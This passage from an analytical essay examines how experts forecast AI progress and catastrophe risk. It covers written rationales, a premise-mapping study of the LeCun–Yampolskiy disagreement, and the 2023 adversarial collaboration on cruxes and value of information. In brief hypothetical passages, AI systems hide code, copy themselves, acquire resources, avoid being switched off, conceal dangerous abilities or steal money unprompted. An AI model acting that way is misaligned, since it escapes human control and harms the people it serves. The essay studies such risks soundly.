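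One summary covers whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter gave about 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis's remark that Google DeepMind was close to a solution, along with AI's success in mathematics competitions. Those who gave low ones replied that competition problems take an afternoon and need only known techniques. Many also pointed out that mathematicians had solved just one of the seven problems in 25 years.

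The summary also showed that the two groups understood the question differently. High forecasters tended to count any meaningful help from AI as "substantially assisting", while low forecasters tended to set a stricter standard. The probabilities alone could not have shown this, so rationales are very useful for telling whether experts disagree about the world or about the meaning of a phrase.

Written rationales are less useful for finding out what produced the forecasts. Suppose every expert had picked a number by gut feeling and then looked for an argument to support it. Those with high numbers would still have cited Hassabis and those with low numbers the 25 years, so the summary would have looked much the same. It would also have left out anything that influenced both groups equally, because it focuses on differences between them.

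A correct forecast also doesn't show that the reason given for it was right. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to solve one of the problems soon because she trusts Hassabis's remark about Google DeepMind, but a rival company's AI solves it first. Her forecast would be correct, even though the work she was counting on didn't produce the solution.

Rationales can also help to explain forecasting errors. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low. After reading a few dozen rationales, an Epoch AI analyst guessed that forecasters had stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the existing trend, and had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores. The analyst said it wasn't clear how forecasters got from believing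 the test was hard to a particular number. One way to check the second guess would be to see whether forecasters who mentioned companies' reluctance gave lower numbers than those who didn't. Even if they did, some might have mentioned it to justify a low number they already had.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters gave probabilities for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

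| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their rationales, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. Ruth wrote essentially the same thing in her box. If people who estimate the risk at 1% and people who estimate it at 20% both give this argument, it can't by itself explain why they disagree. A more likely explanation is that they disagree about whether a catastrophe would ever become so large. Some forecasters, presumably those with lower estimates, expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments into requiring protections.

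The estimates offer some support for the experts' shared written argument that speed matters. The median rose fivefold when the scenario changed from slow to rapid progress. If experts had only been repeating a familiar argument that had no bearing on their estimates, the median would have had no reason to move. But asking about both scenarios also suggests to experts that their answers should differ. Experts who imagine rapid progress may also imagine other changes, such as fiercer competition between countries, so speed may not account for the whole increase.

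Experts also estimated the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the dangers that don't involve AI as substantial. Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as an AI catastrophe. For example, two experts could both expect a war in which AI gives generals bad advice, but only one might count it.

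Forecasters sometimes draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected this early pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected it later argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action. So when a reader knows only that an expert mentioned voluntary restraint, they can't tell which way it moved her forecast, if at all.

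Forecasters can also have very different reasons for agreeing about where AI is heading. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panel members attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to help companies raise their revenues dramatically without hiring more people. Forecasters who agree for such different reasons might well start to disagree if the stock market crashed.

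### Breaking arguments into premises

Summaries like these depend on somebody's judgment about which points matter. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, a paper they first released in 2025, describe a more systematic method. They applied it to nearly eight years of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which guests often talk for two or three hours. It has four main steps:

1. Two language models separately summarize what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. A third model checks the summaries against the transcript and combines them.
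2. Working from the combined summary, two models list the guest's conclusions and the premises that support each one. They label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment, and mark whether the guest stated it. The third model settles on a final version.
3. The models sort the conclusions by topic and outlook, and the researchers pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other guests. For each pair, the models judge whether one person could hold both conclusions.
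4. If not, the models look for premises that conflict. They then ask whether each conflict would disappear if the two guests resolved another one. If it wouldn't, they call it a root disagreement.

One pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his pessimism about controlling it. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and can manage them. He expects AI to improve in small steps, which would let engineers add protections along the way. If some AI systems go rogue, he said, people can use good ones against them. He also argued that past technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures.

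Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. A guarantee would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and an AI that rewrites itself could hide parts of its code elsewhere. Humanity would also get no second chance after extinction. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, which Yampolskiy hadn't stated.

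The models found seven conflicts between the two arguments and identified three as roots:

- Will AI advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could good AI systems contain the damage from rogue ones?
- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about a disaster that allows no second chance?

Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, so none of these disputes is about values. This account makes their disagreement much clearer than several hours of conversation would for most listeners.

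However, the two conclusions may conflict less than the models' assessments suggest. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and with LeCun that the risk is manageable. Most people think about flying this way. Gradual progress is also compatible with AI systems that eventually rewrite themselves.

A root disagreement also isn't necessarily a crux. The models judge whether settling one dispute would remove another from the two arguments, not whether it would change either person's mind. The researchers didn't ask LeCun whether he would become more worried if he came to expect sudden progress.

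### Premises that nobody stated

Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. For 76% of them, the supporting argument contained at least one premise the guest hadn't stated. The table shows how often guests left each kind of premise unstated across all topics. The other columns cover only the pairs of arguments about existential risk in which the models found a conflict.

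| Kind of premise | Left unstated | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Cause | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Value | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 39.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about 39% of the premises but 66% of the root disagreements. Facts were the most common kind of premise, but guests were much less likely to dispute them than other premises. So the guests mostly disagreed about what AI will do and what would cause or prevent a disaster.

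One objection is that people leave their values unstated more often than anything else, so an analysis of what they said could miss conflicts over values. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models fill in unstated values. But the models add only what an argument needs to make sense. Suppose a guest dislikes regulation because he prizes technological progress, but says in public only that the danger is small. His argument is complete without that value, so the models would not add it. The researchers' stronger reply is that opponents in the 2023 structured debate on AI risk had plenty of time to bring out each other's values and still disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

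Two doctoral students checked the models' work by analysing 30 of the summaries themselves and then reviewing the 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from those summaries. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 of the chains without reservation. This is good evidence that the models read a summary much as a careful person would, but it doesn't show what the guests were thinking. Koçak and colleagues themselves warn that expressed reasoning "need not coincide with the private reasoning that produced an opinion".

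The same limit applies to human readers. Ruth wrote that dangerous systems will arrive before anyone has rules for them. To conclude from this that the risk of catastrophe is high, a reader has to add a premise, such as that good rules would prevent one. Her text doesn't show whether she found this premise too obvious to write down or never thought about it.

A reader could also fill the gap in more than one way. Ruth may think laws would stop companies from building dangerous systems, or that laws would only delay the companies until researchers learned to control such systems. If asked, she might accept either suggestion because it fits what she wrote, just as people in the photograph experiments readily explained choices they had never made. And no reader would think of adding the lunch with her colleagues, because her argument works without it.

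### Do good rationales come with good forecasts?

Even if a rationale is a poor record of a forecaster's thinking, it might help readers judge how far to trust the forecast. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, tested this on rationales from geopolitical tournaments, where most questions resolved within a year. They looked for two habits in particular.

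Some rationales use comparison classes, which are groups of similar past cases that show how often something happens. One tournament question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster used past cases, noting that the last known launch was in 2017, while another wrote only that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognise rationales that use comparison classes from words like "last", "year" and "average".

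The other habit was weighing opposing considerations, which the researchers call dialectical complexity. Another program scored this from 1 to 7. A rationale full of "however" would tend to score higher than one that gives reasons for only one side.

Using comparison classes and showing dialectical complexity were both associated with better forecasts. Among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament, their correlations with accuracy were 0.18 and 0.20, respectively. In an earlier set of tournaments, which included superforecasters, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. Longer rationales also correlated with accuracy, but less strongly. Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, so a reader who chose forecasters by their rationales would often choose badly. Tentative words such as "maybe" correlated with accuracy in the 2019 tournament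 but not in the earlier ones.

In one year, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.29 with the program's scores and predicted accuracy less well than those scores did (0.15 compared with 0.33). This is some evidence against the self-reports, but forecasters can consider past cases without writing about them. The program's scores were also imperfect, with a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of the same feature.

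A feature of a rationale can predict accuracy even if it had no influence on the forecast. Suppose that half the forecasters on a panel are conscientious. They are right 80% of the time and mention past cases in 80% of their rationales. The rest are right 60% of the time and mention past cases in 40% of theirs. Suppose also that everyone chooses a number first and writes the rationale afterwards, and that, within each half, mentioning past cases is unrelated to being right. Two-thirds of the rationales that mention past cases then come from conscientious forecasters, compared with a quarter of the others:

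- right when the rationale mentions past cases: ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 60% ≈ 73%
- right when it doesn't: ¼ × 80% + ¾ × 60% = 65%

Readers would have reason to prefer forecasts whose rationales cite past cases, even if those cases hadn't affected any of the forecasts. In the 2019 tournament, the online workers could see one another's forecasts and rationales, so someone could have copied a sensible forecast and then written a sensible rationale for it.

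The earlier tournaments also included an experiment in which the organisers told some forecasters they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, which included using comparison classes. This added about 21 words to the average rationale but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team. Rewarding good rationales may therefore improve the rationales without improving the forecasts much. LEAP's prizes for rationales could have a similar effect, although its organisers also pay for accuracy.

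Nobody knows whether these signs also indicate accuracy in forecasts of AI catastrophe. Past missile tests are a good guide to future ones because there have been many and the next will probably resemble the last. For AI, forecasters first have to decide which past cases are relevant, and that is part of what LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about. On the Millennium Prize question, the forecasters who cited the record of one solution in 25 years mostly gave low probabilities, while those who gave high probabilities either ignored the record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

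## What happened when opposed forecasters searched for their cruxes?

The analysis of LeCun and Yampolskiy shows where their arguments conflict, but nobody asked either man what would change his mind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues put that question to the 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate. The Institute paid them to argue for two months, look for their cruxes and estimate how much each one would change their views. A version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

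### The tournament before it

The project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants worked in teams and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but they hardly persuaded each other on AI. Experts remained far more worried about extinction than superforecasters were, and the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 2.13% for the median superforecaster. The two groups often agreed about the near future, so different short-term expectations didn't seem to explain the gap.

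Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, who thought AI was underhyped, admitted to having been unprepared to explain why, after mostly forgetting that smart people disagreed. If these critics were right, well-chosen people with more time should have moved closer to agreement.

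### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and written good rationales. They also recruited eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected this second group to put the risk above 10%, and found many of its members through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

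Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They also argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

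| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The small shift in each group's median would not have happened if one particular member had kept their original estimate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them, and the sceptics' mean fell although their median rose. Some people in opposite groups were also closer than the medians suggest. The most worried sceptic ended at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

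Participants seemed to understand each other. At the end, they listed the three best arguments for each side, and their accounts of their opponents' case mostly matched the opponents' own. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence for the theory among the best sceptical arguments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

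In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the idea that misunderstanding caused the disagreement, but in their conclusion they call it "strong evidence." "Moderate" seems about right, because a person can repeat an argument accurately without grasping why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

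### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each. All but one concerned events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the answers by value of information, which measures how much a person should expect to change her estimate on learning the answer to a question (Appendix 2). In their main example, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6.2% if it did.

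Nobody asked participants for their estimate if the event didn't happen, because the other three answers determine it. Her current 25% must equal the average of her two future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

25% = (20% × 6.2%) + (80% × *x*)

*x* = (25% − 1.24%) ÷ 80% = 29.7%

So she should raise her estimate to 29.7% if 2030 comes and the event hasn't happened. To score each change, Rosenberg and colleagues use a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a change from an old estimate *q* to a new estimate *p*, it is:

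D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

If the new estimate is right, this is how much better she can expect to score as a forecaster for having switched to it, under a rule that scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The value of information is the average of the two changes, weighted by their probabilities. With logarithms to base 10, that comes to:

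(20% × 0.0536) + (80% × 0.0025) ≈ 0.0127

For comparison, the most informative question possible is whether AI will cause the catastrophe, and the answer is worth 0.244 to someone who puts the risk at 25%. The crux in the example is worth about 5% of that. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the example's numbers to show what a good crux looked like in their study. The median value of each person's best question was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

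These percentages can make a crux seem weaker than it is. The woman in the example should expect her estimate to move by 7.5 percentage points on average, which is a fifth of the 37.5 points it would move on average if she learned the truth. The score is much lower than a fifth because halving the size of a change cuts its score to roughly a quarter.

### When one answer is wrong

Suppose the same participant misjudged her own reaction and would actually lower her estimate only to 12%. The calculated estimate for the other branch then falls from 29.7% to 28.3%, and the crux's value falls from 5.2% to 2.3% of the maximum. An error of less than six points in one answer therefore more than doubled the crux's apparent value.

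A mistake in the stated conditional causes a larger error in the calculated one when the event is likely. If the event has a 20% chance, a four-point mistake shifts the calculated conditional by one point in the opposite direction. If it has an 80% chance, the same mistake shifts it by sixteen points. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, so small mistakes on that question could cause large errors in the calculated conditional.

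People probably do make such mistakes. Participants forecast twice whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. They took about ten minutes the first time and about an hour the next. In the quick forecast, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of existential catastrophe if both disasters happened. In the longer one the figure was 17%, below the group's starting median of 25%. The same disasters therefore raised the group's median in the quick forecast and lowered it in the longer one. Individual answers in the longer forecast ranged from 6% to 90%.

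Appendix 6 describes a check for logical consistency. If a sceptic puts catastrophe at 0.1%, gives an event a 5% chance, and says she would raise her estimate to 3% if it happened, that scenario alone contributes 0.15%, more than her total. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people with inconsistent answers to revise them. Of 647 sets of answers, six remained inconsistent or unrevised, and another seven implied that catastrophe would be certain or impossible if the event didn't happen. The researchers dropped all thirteen, or 2%, and thought this was about what to expect from competent people making a few honest mistakes.

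The check can't show that people predicted their reactions correctly, though. The participant whose overall forecast was 25% could have given any conditional forecast from 0% to 100% for the event she considered 20% likely and still passed. The check is much stricter for sceptics, because an overall forecast of 0.1% leaves very little probability to divide between the cases where the event happens and where it doesn't.

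### The best shared crux

The value of discrimination measures how much two people should expect the gap between their estimates to change when they learn the answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the current gap as D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), where *a* and *b* are the two estimates. They calculate the gap again for each of the two possible answers, average the results, and subtract that average from the current gap. They weight the average using a single probability for the event, which comes from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive result means the pair should expect to disagree less.

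In a hypothetical example, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence is coming and puts the chance of doom at 60%. Bob puts both at 1%, but he would raise his chance of doom to 60% if the technology arrived and lower it to 0.4% if it never did. Alice would stay at 60% either way. Their current gap is 1.28, and it would fall to zero if the technology arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. Averaging their forecasts gives the technology a 50% chance of arriving, so the average future gap is about 0.77. The value of discrimination is the reduction from the current gap, about 0.5. This is an excellent crux because Alice and Bob agree on the risk if the technology arrives but disagree on whether it will.

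Both groups of real participants thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group), so they didn't disagree in that way.

Their best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of discrimination for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The study calls the median pair Blake and Yael.

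| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging their probabilities gives a 22% chance that testers find the abilities. At that probability, the question should close 5.35% of the gap as the formula measures it. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a fall from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original gap. A plain average of the two outcomes gives 21.7. Either way, the best shared crux the project found for 2030 would narrow this pair's gap by only about one percentage point.

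Blake's estimate barely changes with either answer. The gap with Yael narrows only if the testers find nothing and she becomes less worried, and it widens if they find what she fears. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a dramatic test result will bring the two camps together, although some other sceptics would react more strongly. Two of them said they would raise their estimates to 5%, one from 0.02% and the other from 0.5%.

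People on the same side could also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points if the testers found these abilities, but one would drop from 60% to 3%. That participant reasoned that a dangerous system would hide such abilities, so one that demonstrated them openly would probably be on our side. The participants also disagreed about whether it would be a bad sign if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates.

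Several popular topics were not cruxes. The data page for the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk at 3% and would keep it there even if major AI-assisted cyberattacks occurred, so that question has a value of zero for her. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US would require testing before deployment and whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year.

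A testing law could get a value of zero even though many rationales, like Ruth's, are about governments acting too slowly, because two effects could cancel out. The law might make AI safer, but its passage might also suggest that AI had become alarming enough to frighten politicians. Most participants seem to have considered everything they would learn about the world from an event, so we can't tell from their answers what they thought the event itself would do.

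### Other people's minds

Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people they already agreed with would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would say they had halved their estimates.

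| Event by 2030 | Median value to sceptics | Median value to concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become much more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become much less worried | 0% | 2.43% |

*Values are percentages of the most a question could be worth to that person.*

The second question would probably push the groups further apart. If the researchers don't change their minds, the concerned participants should become slightly more worried, while most of the sceptics wouldn't react. One sceptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently, so there was little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

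Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, and doubt they meant that they would simply copy their friends. If forecasters with similar standards became alarmed, something alarming had probably happened. This is sensible, and it fits the sceptics especially well because nine of them belonged to the group whose opinion the question was about, so whatever convinced the others would probably reach them too.

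Still, the conditional forecasts don't show whether participants would be learning from the alignment researchers or conforming to them. If the researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, about a quarter of the group's starting median. Participants may have imagined the researchers cutting their estimates by far more than half, or overestimated how strongly they themselves would react.

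The sceptics' result is less secure than the concerned group's. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their eleven sceptics to see how much the rankings depended on who happened to take part. The superforecaster question beat each of its rivals in only about 75% of these samples. It also had the most inconsistent or implausible answers, with four sets excluded in the consistency check.

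Asking forecasters about their peers can also reveal possible influences that their rationales leave out, like Ruth's lunch. If the organisers had asked what her estimate would be if those two colleagues lowered theirs to 1%, she might well have given a much lower number. That would make their opinion a crux for her. It wouldn't prove that the lunch had raised her estimate, but it would give the organisers a good reason to ask who she had been talking to.

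### The reasons people gave for moving

Appendix 4 lists each participant's first and last estimates, with their reasons for any change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policy responses to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which they had left out of their original estimate.

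The news in those months makes this explanation plausible. GPT-4 had just come out, regulators had begun to respond, and many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about its risks. But the study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news without joining the debate, so the only evidence that the news moved these participants, rather than the sceptics' arguments, is what they said. A concerned researcher might also find it easier to credit the news than to admit that an opponent had a point.

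Some did credit the project with changing their estimates. One participant went from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions and quick forecasts drew attention to futures in which AI takes over without wiping people out. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that an analogy with other human species, which died out after *Homo sapiens* appeared, was less bleak than it had seemed. The sixth gave no reason.

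The sceptics' explanations were more varied, and some were remarkably frank:

- One doubled an estimate because most people's were higher, adding "Wisdom of the crowds."
- One said that an earlier figure had been too high, partly out of a dislike of forecasting 0%.
- One had misread the definition of catastrophe, and raised the estimate on noticing that it covered a collapse that led to extinction only after 2100.
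- One raised an estimate partly on hearing that somebody else saw more risk than expected.

Another sceptic's initial forecast was one in a hundred million. On a call, this person guessed that there was an even chance of changing it in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that it must already be too low. An estimate should equal the average of what one expects to believe later, which is the same rule that fixed the missing branch in the worked example. The sceptic raised the forecast tenfold, and later tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic."

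The forecasters' candour makes these accounts fairly believable. The accounts also show that some estimates depended on how the forecaster felt about small numbers, or on what others had said, not just on arguments about AI. However, the frankest explanations mostly came from sceptics who made tiny changes to their estimates. Someone who has built a career on AI safety may find it harder to say that she picked a number because it felt right.

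### Why did so little change?

One explanation is that the cruxes resolved too soon. Events before 2030 provide only limited evidence about the rest of the century, and the groups disagreed a lot about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the groups were much closer. The median estimate of the chance that none of these outcomes would happen was 60% in the concerned group and 70% among the sceptics.

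The one question that looked beyond 2030 suggests that longer horizons might produce better cruxes for one side without producing shared ones. For the concerned group, rapid economic growth by 2070 was worth 8.9% of the maximum, far more than any question about 2030. For the sceptics it was worth only 0.02%, and it was likely to widen the gap between the two groups.

Arithmetic also limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise to 1%. So a low value of information doesn't by itself show that a sceptic is closed-minded. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, which might move them much more than any single event.

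Rosenberg and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that a long chain of events would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and thought that a long chain of events would have to go right for humanity to survive. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. News about a particular AI system would not easily settle which worldview is better.

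This fits what participants wrote, but what looks like a difference in temperament may be a difference in circumstances. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another asked whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Trusting them only on AI could be special pleading, but the study didn't test whether the group does this.

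Motives could also have kept the two sides apart. A third reader thought AI safety researchers had the stronger motive to hold their position, because those who turn out to be right would be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters also have reputations, and one who has publicly dismissed a danger may be reluctant to take it back. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that motivated reasoning is possible but don't measure it. They noticed that sceptics worked longer and met more deadlines, but this may reflect personality and is little evidence of who was reasoning honestly.

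The explanation most relevant to stated reasons is that participants spent eight weeks debating justifications that hadn't produced their estimates. If Ruth's opponents persuaded her that governments can act quickly, she might concede the point and still say 8%. The study's results roughly fit this explanation, but they would also fit a debate in which everyone gave their real reasons and found the other side's replies weak. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to find people who gave up an argument they had called important and see whether their estimates changed.

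Small shifts also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their own beliefs or their opponent's. About 34% described some updating, 24% described none, and 41% gave complicated answers. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories. These figures are also self-reports, and scholars may prefer to say that both sides learned something.

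Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a lack of engagement doesn't explain the disagreement and that events by 2030 explain little of it. They attribute more of it to differences in long-term expectations and worldviews, and say they don't know why people's worldviews differ. This is a reasonable conclusion about the 22 participants, but the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Nearly all the sceptics were generalist forecasters and all the concerned participants were specialists, so the study can't separate the effect of holding a view from the effect of belonging to a profession. People with middling estimates, who may be easier to persuade, weren't included.

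Rosenberg and colleagues also point out an inconsistency in the concerned group. Its members often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. Their median estimate would be 20% if the US adopted at least four of twelve proposals by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and about 23% if it didn't. Yet within two months, a few had lowered their estimates, citing policy attention. One halved a 60% estimate before any such law had passed. They may have been reacting to a change in the political mood, which the policy questions didn't cover. If not, they had misjudged either how much policy would affect their estimates or why they had lowered them.

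## Do forecasters change their minds when the evidence they named arrives?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, what the concerned group said about policy did not match how some of its members reacted to it. Organisers could look for such mismatches deliberately by recording what a forecaster says she would believe if an event happened, then asking her again after it happens.

Checking whether forecasters update when the evidence they named arrives tests whether their stated cruxes are real, and helps show what drives their estimates. If an expert says her estimate is low because AI can't do original mathematics, and her estimate stays just as low after AI does some, then that belief probably wasn't what kept it low.

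### One event and two estimates

Suppose a sceptic named Owen puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%. He gives a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will steal $100 million without any human directing it, and says he would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 4% if that happened. The theft happens in 2027, but when the organisers ask him again, he still says 1%.

Perhaps Owen misjudged himself and the theft was never a crux for him. But there are several innocent explanations:

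- Other news offset the theft. It did raise his estimate to 4%, but then researchers found a much better way to control AI systems, and he came back down to 1%.
- The event met the criteria only technically. The AI system was a payments program that sent the money to the wrong account and kept sending it.
- The theft happened in a different way from the one he had imagined. He had assumed that AI would need to become far more capable first, but it succeeded because one bank had terrible security.
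- His answers were rough guesses, and on another day he might have said 2% both times.

The third explanation reflects a general problem with conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates it with an election. If voters turn to the opposition when the economy is bad, a forecaster can reasonably expect a bad economy after an opposition win without thinking the opposition would cause it. Similarly, Owen's 4% included everything he thought he would learn about the state of AI from a theft, but he learned less from the actual theft than he had expected.

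Events can also fall just short of a question's criteria. One LEAP question was about governments restricting the initial release of an AI system. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the models were already out. An expert who had said that a restriction would change her estimate might reasonably have reacted to this order, even though the event in the question hadn't happened.

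Organisers can rule out some innocent explanations by comparing many forecasters. Suppose fifty people had given the same answers as Owen, and another fifty had said 1% whether or not the theft happened. If the theft happened and the new control method then cut everyone's estimate to a quarter, the first fifty would be back at 1% and the others at 0.25%. The first group would seem not to have reacted to the theft, but their estimates would be four times as high as the second group's, as their earlier answers implied.

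The organisers also need to use the right starting point. By the rule that an estimate should equal the average of what one expects to believe later, Owen's original answers imply that he would drop to 0.25% if no theft happened by the deadline. Suppose that by early 2027 smaller thefts have convinced him that a big one is 90% likely. He should already be at about 3.6%:

(90% × 4%) + (10% × 0.25%) ≈ 3.6%

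Someone who asked him for his estimate the day before the theft and again the day after would see almost no change and might conclude that he had ignored the theft. The fair comparison is between his estimate after the theft and the 1% he gave at the beginning.

If 2028 passes without a theft, that would also test Owen, whose estimate should then fall to 0.25%. Forecasters may find it harder to update when nothing happens than when a theft occurs, because no news report would prompt them to do it.

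### Memory for earlier beliefs

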